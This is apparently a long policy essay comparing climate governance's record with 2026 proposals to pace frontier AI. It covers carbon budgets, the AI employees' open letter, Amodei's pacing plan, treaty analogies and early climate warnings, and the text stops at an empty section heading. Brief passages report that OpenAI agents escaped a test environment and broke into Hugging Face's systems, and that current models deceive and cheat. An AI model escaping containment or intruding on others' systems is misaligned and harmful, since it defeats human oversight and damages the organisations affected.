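# What climate governance's failures teach about pacing AI

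## The climate record and the proposals to pace AI

Climate governance consists of the treaties, scientific institutions and national policies with which governments try to limit global warming. It is nearly forty years old, long enough to have a record, while the governance of artificial intelligence is much younger. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, and more than a thousand of their employees, began to call for *pacing*, which means deliberately setting the speed at which AI capabilities advance rather than halting development. Their concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Like the scientists who first warned of warming, those calling for pacing describe a harm that lies mostly in the future, that would fall on people everywhere, and that many well-informed people doubt. The two cases are only loosely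 alike, but they are similar enough to make the climate record worth studying for anyone who wants to set the pace of AI.

### Why lost time matters for carbon dioxide

Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air centuries from now, so the temperature depends on the total emitted since industrialisation and little on any single year's emissions. A country that halves its emissions still adds to that total, and warming stops roughly when global net emissions reach zero. Any temperature limit therefore leaves a fixed amount that can still be emitted, which climate scientists call the carbon budget. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C at about 130 billion tonnes, or some three years of emissions at the current rate, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next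 few years*.

Under a fixed carbon budget, waiting a year to start cutting emissions takes two years off the time available for the cuts. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A straight-line decline to zero produces half of what constant emissions would over the same period, so a budget of 130 billion tonnes allows a decline lasting about six and a half years. (This agrees with the one pathway inside the budget that Health Policy Watch reported from UNEP, in which emissions fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031.) If governments wait a year before they start, the world uses up 40 billion tonnes of the budget, and the remaining 90 billion allows a decline of only four and a half years.

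A later generation also can't easily undo the excess, because that would require removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. The most ambitious pathway still open requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, equal to eight years of present emissions. UNEP considers it uncertain whether the world can do this, according to its executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

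### What governments built, and what came of it

Governments had institutions for dealing with climate change. In 1988 two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an assessment body that reviews existing research for governments and reports what scientists know and how certain they are. In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose members have met almost every year since 1995 at the Conference of the Parties (COP). In 1997 they added the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for richer countries. In 2015 they adopted the Paris Agreement, under which every country sets its own pledge towards a shared aim of holding warming well below 2°C while trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

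UNEP compares emissions with those aims in its annual Emissions Gap Report, the seventeenth of which it published on 21 October 2026. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas by its warming effect. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the margin of error is 5.5 billion, so it is too early to say emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully delivering the pledges would lower that only to 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

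UNEP also declared that warming can no longer be kept within 1.5°C or exceed it only temporarily by less than 0.1°C ("no or limited overshoot"), an outcome it had treated as possible until this edition. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century. That scenario requires the world to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the new national pledges add up to a cut of 11–15 per cent if governments carry out every one. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist and co-author of a UNEP report on overshoot, said in Inside Climate News' *Climate 'Overshoot' Is Coming* that the world had failed to act on the options for rapid cuts that it had 15 or 20 years ago.

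In November, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national climate policies, reached much the same result as UNEP. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) reports that collective action has essentially stalled for five years in a row because advances in some countries and retreats in others cancel out. The group projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Its current-policy projection was 2.6°C from 2021 to 2024, but it attributes the small rise mostly to revised data, so it would not be fair to say that action is worsening. UNEP uses some of the tracker's data, so the agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

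### What did improve

The outlook has nevertheless improved. In 2019, as Scoop's *UN emissions report* records, UNEP expected 3.2°C of warming even if countries met their Paris commitments. In 2026, it expected 2.6°C on the same condition. However, researchers at IIASA, an Austrian institute that contributed to UNEP's 2025 report, attributed 0.1°C of that year's apparent improvement to changes in method. The projection also rose between 2025 and 2026, from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C if countries fully delivered their pledges.

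Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts expected ten years ago. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean electricity met all of the growth in world power demand in 2025, and the alternatives to fossil fuels are cheaper than ever. Global emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the quarter-century before the Paris Agreement and by 0.8 per cent a year afterwards. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies affect emissions.

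It is harder to say how much of this the treaty itself caused. UNEP described the Paris Agreement's role in lowering the projections as "pivotal", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* coverage of the 2025 edition. But UNEP is a UN agency judging a UN treaty, and nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had not signed it. Solar panels might have become cheap anyway, though perhaps later.

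"Failure" here therefore means that governments fell well short of goals they had chosen themselves, despite decades of warnings, and lost options by waiting. They did act, and some of what they did worked. If every government kept its promises for the next decade, projected warming would fall by only 0.1 or 0.2 of a degree, which would leave it more than a full degree above 1.5°C. In the near term, then, weak promises are a bigger problem than broken ones. Climate Action Tracker calculates that warming would stop at 2.1°C if governments also met their binding long-term targets, and at 1.9°C if they met every target they have announced. These long-term commitments are strong, but most of the policies that would make them credible do not exist yet.

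### What the advocates of pacing ask for

The main documents on pacing date from the second half of 2026. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted the text with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and a few days later the software developer Willison quoted a total of 1,324.

According to the signers, AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may then need to slow this progress to gain time. The signers argue that no company or country will slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it, and that the world currently has no technical or legal means of slowing everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop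 such means.

The AI workers who signed in July asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Economists would say that they wanted option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed for this reason. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

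The letter cannot be taken as the view of the industry's workforce, because few employees signed it. By a count that thezvi quotes, the signers made up 9.8 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. A larger share of senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

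Six weeks later one of the signers, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, chiefly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

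Amodei also explains in the essay what the extra time would be for. He writes that slowing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show deception, cheating and other faults that researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This holds only if companies spend the time on safety research and the research succeeds.

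His plan has three steps, and each one depends on the cooperation of more parties than the one before.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need help from governments, since some forms of agreement between competitors raise legal difficulties.
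3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as compliance can be verified.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes options within the last step that vary in difficulty. Amodei thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

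Embedding evaluators is the one step a company can take alone, but it does not slow AI development. It allows others to check a promise about pace, but someone still has to make that promise. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators and turned to legislation that would create that commitment.

### How pacing differs from a pause

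A pause stops a defined kind of work for a time, while pacing lets it continue at a chosen speed. The best-known call for a pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) draws on interviews with early signers about their motives. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for it. Those who want pacing mostly reject both proposals. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and it is possible to build AI safely.

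Advocates of a pause have to say which work must stop and what would allow it to resume, while advocates of pacing have to choose a rate, which requires some measure of how fast capabilities are advancing. Amodei's September essay contains no such number. He expects that progress "will still seem fast", which describes how pacing would feel and gives a regulator little to enforce. Berkowitz (2026) wrote at the time, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, that it remained to be seen whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" means.

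In practice, pacing and pausing also overlap. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause. thezvi, who welcomes the distinction between the two, would still require a company to stop training frontier models whenever it cannot pass safety tests. If governments paced the industry, individual companies could well make many temporary stops. The aim of pacing is not a general halt, though most of its advocates would accept occasional halts.

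### Who backed the call and who opposed it

Industry leaders voiced support within hours of the first essay, on 12 September, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman then agreed that the frontier needed pacing. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the most guarded endorsement, calling the direction correct and saying that the details needed working through. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

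These statements come from people with a great deal of money at stake, and there is more than one way to read them. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, was harsher. He dared the companies to slow down voluntarily and said that if they did not, the call was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. His dare is a reasonable test. Anthropic's evaluators are some evidence in the companies' favor, but so far they show openness to inspection rather than a slower pace.

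President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because whoever wins in AI wins. He conceded that guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to Semafor, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already objected in July that superintelligence should not be confined to a few institutions, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the employees' letter.

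The US government's conduct was less consistent than the president's words. Nolan describes how, in the two months before the letter, the administration had restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay part of a release. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in early August the government added a voluntary security review before release, whose terms remained unclear. By November the White House had issued an accord on superintelligence that, in Amodei's account, favoured steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Officials were already influencing the speed of AI case by case, without an agreed policy for doing so.

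Other critics think pacing does not go far enough. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, went through the July letter clause by clause and concluded that it understated the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

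The advocates partly concede the objection about China. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because beyond that point unpaced Chinese projects would pull ahead. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown would also affect many people's savings.

Climate policymakers have faced versions of most of these difficulties, and their experience is a guide to the tasks involved in pacing AI. The first task is to test how closely the two problems resemble each other. Policymakers must then judge when an early warning deserves action before the harm is visible, how much to slow down while the risk is poorly understood, and what kind of body should assess the science for governments. They also have to deal with rivals, who can gain by staying outside an agreement and benefiting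 from others' restraint without restraining themselves, which economists call free-riding. Governments that do agree must choose a form for the agreement, such as binding targets like Kyoto's, pledges like those of Paris, or a phase-out schedule like that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They must also decide exactly what to limit, how to check compliance, and how to keep the policy in force when powerful groups turn against it. Judging which climate institutions would work for AI requires considering all of these tasks.

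## Testing how far AI resembles climate change

The record of climate governance can guide the pacing of AI only where the two problems work in the same way. Comparisons usually begin by noting that both threaten the whole world, both are uncertain, and both let someone profit now from a harm that comes later. Such lists of similarities establish little, for reasons that philosophers of science have explained.

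### How to judge an analogy

One can argue by analogy that because AI resembles climate change in certain known respects, it probably shares some further feature of climate change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for telling good arguments of this kind from bad ones. Counting similarities does not work. "Has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among lines, but if swans of one colour gather in groups, that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. A single difference can also outweigh many similarities. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction from an analogy with flowing fluid, but the philosopher Mary Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that the total amount of heat, unlike the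 amount of fluid, can change.

Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, proposes that anyone who draws an analogy must be able to say which features produced the result in the familiar case, and must not know that the new case lacks any of them. One popular climate lesson, for example, is that cooperation becomes easier once clean technology is cheap. A country that cares nothing about warming will still buy solar panels if they supply the same electricity for less. The lesson therefore depends on a substitute that gives buyers what they already wanted. If AI has no such substitute, the lesson does not apply to it, however much else the two problems have in common.

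Causes are harder to identify in history than in physics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and some of them include this caveat. As with the Paris Agreement, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The nuclear age has also happened only once, and the historical record may be biased.

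The same review gives a good example of a misleading analogy. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But the agency monitors a physical substance, while software is easy to copy and hard to detect. The memory of Hiroshima also united governments, whereas they agree on no comparable danger from AI. Some researchers then proposed advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. That analogy is closer, but chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up, and nuclear material cannot be copied the way a trained model can.

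Nuclear and climate history are also both varied enough to supply a precedent for almost any proposal. People can cite the Montreal Protocol to support a binding treaty, or Kyoto as a reason to distrust treaties.

Hatz nevertheless defends such comparisons because we can also learn from the differences, such as why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Failed proposals are useful too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. By one account, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. People who design AI agreements can expect a similar refusal if their terms preserve the leader's advantage.

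### Nine features side by side

The table compares climate change with frontier AI on the features that matter most to an agreement. The last column shows how each difference affects the chances of agreeing to pace AI.

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical theory | Physics links emissions to temperature | No theory predicts which dangers a stronger model will bring | Harder |
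| Unit of harm | Tonnes of gas, degrees of warming | No agreed measure of danger | Harder |
| Time from cause to damage | Decades to centuries | Possibly a few years | Mixed: stronger motive, less time |
| Decisive actors | Billions of emitters, nearly 200 governments | A handful of companies, a few governments, a concentrated chip supply | Easier, for now |
| Who bears the harm | Often people who emitted little, many not yet born | Everyone, if humans lose control; mostly outsiders for lesser harms | Easier, if leaders believe the worst case |
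| Is the restrained activity the prize? | No, people want energy and not emissions | Yes, capability is what developers are after | Harder |
| Substitutes | Solar, wind and batteries, often cheaper | None for greater capability, though existing models remain | Harder |
| Military value | Little in emissions themselves | High | Harder |
| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Developers can withdraw a model, but not one whose copies have spread | Mixed |

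Five of the nine rows point to a harder bargain. Each row matters only to the lessons that depend on it, so it would be a mistake to treat the count as a score.

### What people can know, and how soon

Climate negotiators argue about who should cut emissions, but they know roughly what a given cut will achieve. Nobody knows what a given slowdown in AI would achieve, even roughly. The difference is one of degree, because the climate is also a complex system, in which effects can cascade and rare outcomes can be extreme. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) looks to climate policy for that reason. AI forecasters have had trouble even predicting ability on a defined test, a much simpler task than predicting danger, which is harder to define. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters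 expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the following June, but it scored 50.3 per cent.

AI lacks a unit of measurement because it lacks a theory to base one on. Steve Newman's 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that AI is the harder problem partly because thermometers measure warming objectively, while nothing comparable measures AI capabilities, let alone risks. Regulators can measure compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, but compute is an input, not a measure of capabilities or risks. Governments can divide a carbon budget among themselves because a tonne of carbon counts the same wherever someone emits it. Any climate policy that shares out or trades a quantity is therefore harder to apply to AI.

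The delay between cause and damage is shorter for AI than for climate change, so a politician who ignores a warning about AI may still be in office when the harm arrives. That was seldom true of climate change, so the motive to act should be stronger. But a shorter delay also leaves less time to negotiate, and climate negotiators needed eighteen years to get from Kyoto to Paris. Writers on AI disagree about how much time there is. Newman thought in 2023 that the serious risks were in the medium and long term and that society still had time to prepare. By 2026, an article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, put the possible catastrophes within several years and called AI "climate change on steroids". The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports the shorter estimate.

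### Who decides and who suffers

AI has an advantage over climate change in that fewer parties must agree. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that four company heads backed pacing in September, though only Amodei had sketched out the details. No four executives could have spoken for a comparable share of the world's emissions. Frontier training also needs thousands of advanced chips in one large installation, with power and cooling to match, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the supply chain for those chips as concentrated and often brittle.

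Grey and Segerie take the opposite view, that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change. The two claims are compatible if they refer to different groups. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but many can adapt, run or misuse one that someone else has released. Only a policy aimed at training can therefore rely on involving a small number of parties. Even that advantage may not last, because the number of capable developers is growing. Having few parties is also a risk, since a single refusal can defeat the agreement.

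The distribution of harm could also make AI easier to govern. Many of the people whom warming hurts most emitted very little, so large emitters can gain from delay. If humans lost control of an advanced AI, however, its builders would suffer with everyone else. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which supports a ban on superintelligence, argues that leaders who expected to die from it would sincerely keep a treaty and help to enforce it. This is plausible, but it depends entirely on what leaders believe, and President Trump dismissed such fears in September. The public also worries more about other harms. In an Anthropic survey that the climate campaigner quotes, 64 per cent of respondents worried about job losses, while AI escaping control came last at 27 per cent. Job losses hurt workers and not the companies that cause them, so AI looks much like climate change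 in the harm that more people worry about.

### What restraint gives up

Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product of heat, light and transport, which people will accept from other sources. Pacing AI is different because it restrains the very capability that frontier developers want. The campaigner remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, as some people claim AI will.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, expresses this difference as a game between two players, with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). It assumes that in the long run both countries get a 4 if both cut emissions, so each has reason to cut if it trusts the other to do so. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most tasks. In the AGI game, a player gets a 4 for racing while the other holds back, a 3 if both hold back, a 2 if both race, and a 1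 for holding back alone, so racing is the better choice whatever the other player does.

According to the post, three things gradually turn the climate game into one that rewards cooperation: damage accumulates and shrinks the gains from polluting, everyone can see the damage, and countries deal with each other repeatedly. By contrast, an AI lead does not lose its value over time, outsiders cannot easily see a rival's safety failures, and the winner might settle the contest in one round.

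The argument is weak because its author chose the rankings. The climate rankings are optimistic, since governments have still not cut emissions enough after three decades of visible damage and yearly meetings. The AI rankings assume that the winner keeps control of what it builds. The post concedes that if racing makes loss of control more likely, the winner's 4 falls towards a 1, and mutual restraint becomes the best outcome for both. Evidence about whether developers can control their models would therefore affect the AI rankings as rising temperatures affect the climate rankings. Pacing also requires a smaller sacrifice than the game assumes, because a developer who slows down loses time and perhaps a lead, but keeps the technology.

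The lesson about cheap clean technology does not carry over to AI, because AI has no comparable substitute. By Newman's figures, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and the fall in price attracted buyers who had no interest in the climate. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. The closest thing to a substitute is the AI that already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current applications available. This would satisfy many users, but not a company or government that wants to be ahead.

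Newman lists cost as one way AI is an easier problem than climate change, because safety measures are trivially cheap next to rebuilding the world's energy system. That is true of safety research and testing, but less true of a slowdown, because much of the stock market's value depends on expectations about AI.

AI's military value also sets it apart from climate change. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn From Climate Change* recalls the American backlash when Kyoto exempted China from cuts, but that dispute was about economic competitiveness. In AI, each side also fears for its security, and *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only for a government confident that its rival is constrained too. The computers that train commercial models may also serve intelligence agencies and armies, so inspectors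 could learn military secrets.

Arms control is a better guide here than climate policy, but an imperfect one. Daley warns that some nuclear treaties rested on parity and mutual vulnerability, which may be absent in an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

AI can be easier or harder to reverse than carbon dioxide emissions. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it alone holds the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Once the company releases the weights, copies spread easily and nobody can recall them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear material does not spread so easily. In the worst case, human extinction, there would be no recovery. This strengthens the argument for early caution, but it also makes an agreement more fragile. A climate treaty that countries only half obey still prevents some warming, whereas one release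 of a dangerous model could undo years of compliance by everyone else.

### What the published comparisons recommend

Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, argues in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that climate policy is the longest experiment anyone has run in managing a slow risk to civilisation, and that people in AI safety mostly ignore it. A reader who works on climate agreed with many of her parallels but could not see what to do with them. To this reader they were mainly bad news about how hard it is to act wisely on such problems. Schwab accepted that her article was more diagnosis than advice and offered three lessons:

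- Make specific capability thresholds legally binding, so that a model that crosses one cannot be deployed. She credits Montreal's success to the measurable indicators that scientists gave policymakers.
- Make it costly to leave an agreement. Paris failed partly because exit was free, in her view, while Montreal included trade measures against countries that stayed out.
- Work through the political channels that climate groups and others have spent decades building.

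The reply answers the objection, but the lessons are not equally sound. Thresholds depend on a measurable indicator, which AI lacks, and Schwab herself notes that benchmarks are hard to set for fast-moving systems. Exit costs are more promising, because a country outside an agreement might still need its members' chips or markets. But they would not have fixed the main weakness of Paris, that countries promised too little, and a penalty for leaving might lead countries to promise even less. The advice about political channels depends on how legislatures work and hardly at all on whether AI resembles climate change.

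Other writers would question thresholds because they are arbitrary. The climate campaigner regrets that the movement presented 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which the science never described, and had to rebuild its message when the world passed that level in 2024. Newman calls such targets rallying cries and expects any limit on AI to be just as arbitrary. He allows one exception, the point at which AI could escape human control, but nobody knows where that point is. A legal threshold can be arbitrary and still useful, as speed limits are, provided nobody mistakes it for the boundary between safe and dangerous.

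Newman mainly recommends working patiently over the long term by building organisations, winning over the public with hopeful messages, collecting small victories and being ready when technical solutions arrive. His model is the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, which drew on decades of such work. There may not be decades to do the same for AI. His advice to build organisations before settling on a policy applies better to AI, because it is worth following on any timescale.

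Resources offers four lessons. The only one about pace is that a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy. The others are to give communities near data centres a share of the benefits, invest some of AI's profits in a permanent public fund, and plan for workers who lose their jobs. These three rest on experience with pipelines, oil revenues and coal towns, and the resemblance is close because a data centre is also a large industrial project. Following them would spread the gains from AI more fairly but would not slow its development.

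The campaigner also faults climate advocates for neglecting adaptation, relying too much on facts and fear, expecting disasters to force action, and dismissing China as an obstacle. China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. That is a fair warning against writing off a rival, but China had panels to sell, and it would have no comparable product if it slowed its own AI.

The point about disasters fits with a proposal from Chatham House, a British policy institute, to draft AI agreements before a crisis creates the will to sign them. American officials had an amendment on HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, ready years before governments agreed to phase them down at Kigali in 2016. That lesson applies to AI as long as political openings arrive suddenly and close soon, which is at least as likely in AI as in climate policy.

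These comparisons often cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked. In a forum exchange on Dlal's page, one participant called it an exceptionally easy case because the industry was concentrated, with few plants and simple substitutes. Another replied that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of laboratories in a single country. That reply leaves out China's developers and doesn't address substitutes. Grey and Segerie add two more conditions for the protocol's success, a clear scientific consensus and financial help for poorer countries. Governments could arrange similar financial help for AI, but they can't produce a scientific consensus simply by deciding to.

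A lesson from climate policy carries over to AI only if AI shares the feature that produced it. All of these judgements apply this rule, and it holds for every task that follows. Anyone proposing to borrow a climate institution should first say what made it succeed or fail, then show that AI has the same feature now. If the feature is missing, the history can still be a warning. If nobody knows why the institution worked, its success is a reason to try something similar on a small scale, but a weak reason to base a treaty on it.

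## Judging an early warning before harm is visible

An early warning is credible evidence of a possible harm, available before the harm is obvious. Whoever receives one has to decide whether to believe it without the most convincing proof, which is the damage itself. Governments have faced this decision about climate change since at least 1979, and enough time has passed to compare the warnings with what happened.

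### What scientists said in 1979, 1983 and 1988

In July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, because the White House wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of global warming. The panel could not judge this from temperature records. According to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019), the world had if anything cooled since the middle of the century, and some of the media speculated about an ice age. The panel therefore examined the theory, comparing the available computer models of the atmosphere and searching for any physical effect that might cancel the warming they predicted.

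*Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would most probably cause warming of about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Climate scientists call this warming climate sensitivity. *Science* headlined its summary of the report "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault", according to All Our Yesterdays' *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5–4°C, so in 42 years the central estimate did not change and the range narrowed mostly at the lower end.

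The panel also explained that the absence of visible warming was not reassuring, because the oceans could absorb heat for decades and delay the rise in air temperature. By the time anyone noticed a change, the air might already hold enough carbon dioxide to make a substantial change inevitable. According to the foreword, a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. The panel said that nobody could yet adequately project the consequences for particular regions, and so for people.

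In 1980 Congress ordered the National Academy of Sciences to make a fuller study of what carbon dioxide would do to the climate, the economy and society, as part of a law that subsidised synthetic fuel made from coal and shale. The academy published the study, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. The committee that wrote it expected warming and worried about it, and its chairman, the physicist William Nierenberg, summed up the message as "concern, but not panic". The committee recommended more research, including research into other fuels, and no near-term change in energy policy.

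Historians disagree about how the committee arrived at that advice. Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had played down the worries of the committee's physical scientists. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel went through the committee's papers and found no major dissent among its members (*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, 2010). Of more than twenty reviewers, only two were unhappy with the report's balance, and one of them wanted it to do more to calm people.

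The chairman's son led the writing of that defence, so he is hardly neutral. But other reports from the time support his narrower claim that few official bodies wanted emission cuts. A group of defence advisers called JASON had forecast 2–3°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide and still thought it too early for far-reaching measures. Two days before *Changing Climate* came out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a much more alarming report, forecasting more than 5°C of warming by 2100, but the agency too proposed only research and adaptation. The only effective policy the agency found was a ban on coal and shale oil from 2000, which it calculated would still leave 3.5°C of warming and judged politically impossible.

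The climate warning stopped being early around 23 June 1988, when the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent confident that the world was warming and not just fluctuating. He added that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Many of his colleagues thought this premature, and the IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995.

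### How the forecasts held up

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures later observed. Ten matched the observations within the margin of error. A climate projection combines a guess about future emissions with a calculation of how the climate will respond to them. When the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about emissions, 14 of the 17 matched.

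Their measure of accuracy, the skill score, compares a forecast with the lazy assumption that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − |forecast trend − observed trend| ÷ |observed trend|

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The middle of Hansen's three 1988 scenarios predicted about 50 per cent more warming than occurred, so it scored about 50 per cent. Most of the error came from his assumptions about gases other than carbon dioxide. Methane and the refrigerant gases known as CFCs grew more slowly than he expected, partly because governments restricted CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. A warning can therefore look exaggerated partly because people acted on it.

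Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) applied the same measure to an oil company's projections in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*. They gathered every known projection that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 per cent of them proved accurate. On average they implied warming of 0.20°C a decade and had a skill score of 72 per cent, compared with 38 to 66 per cent for Hansen's scenarios.

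ExxonMobil denies that it knew better than it said, and its scientists did publish some of this research. The projections are good evidence of what the company's own experts believed, but they are not fully independent evidence that the theory was right, because some came from outside models that the company's scientists had reproduced.

Both studies assessed predictions of temperature, not of damage. The basic physics behind the warning was sound from the start, but in 1979 nobody could have shown with the same confidence how much harm 3°C of warming would do.

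### How people discounted the warnings

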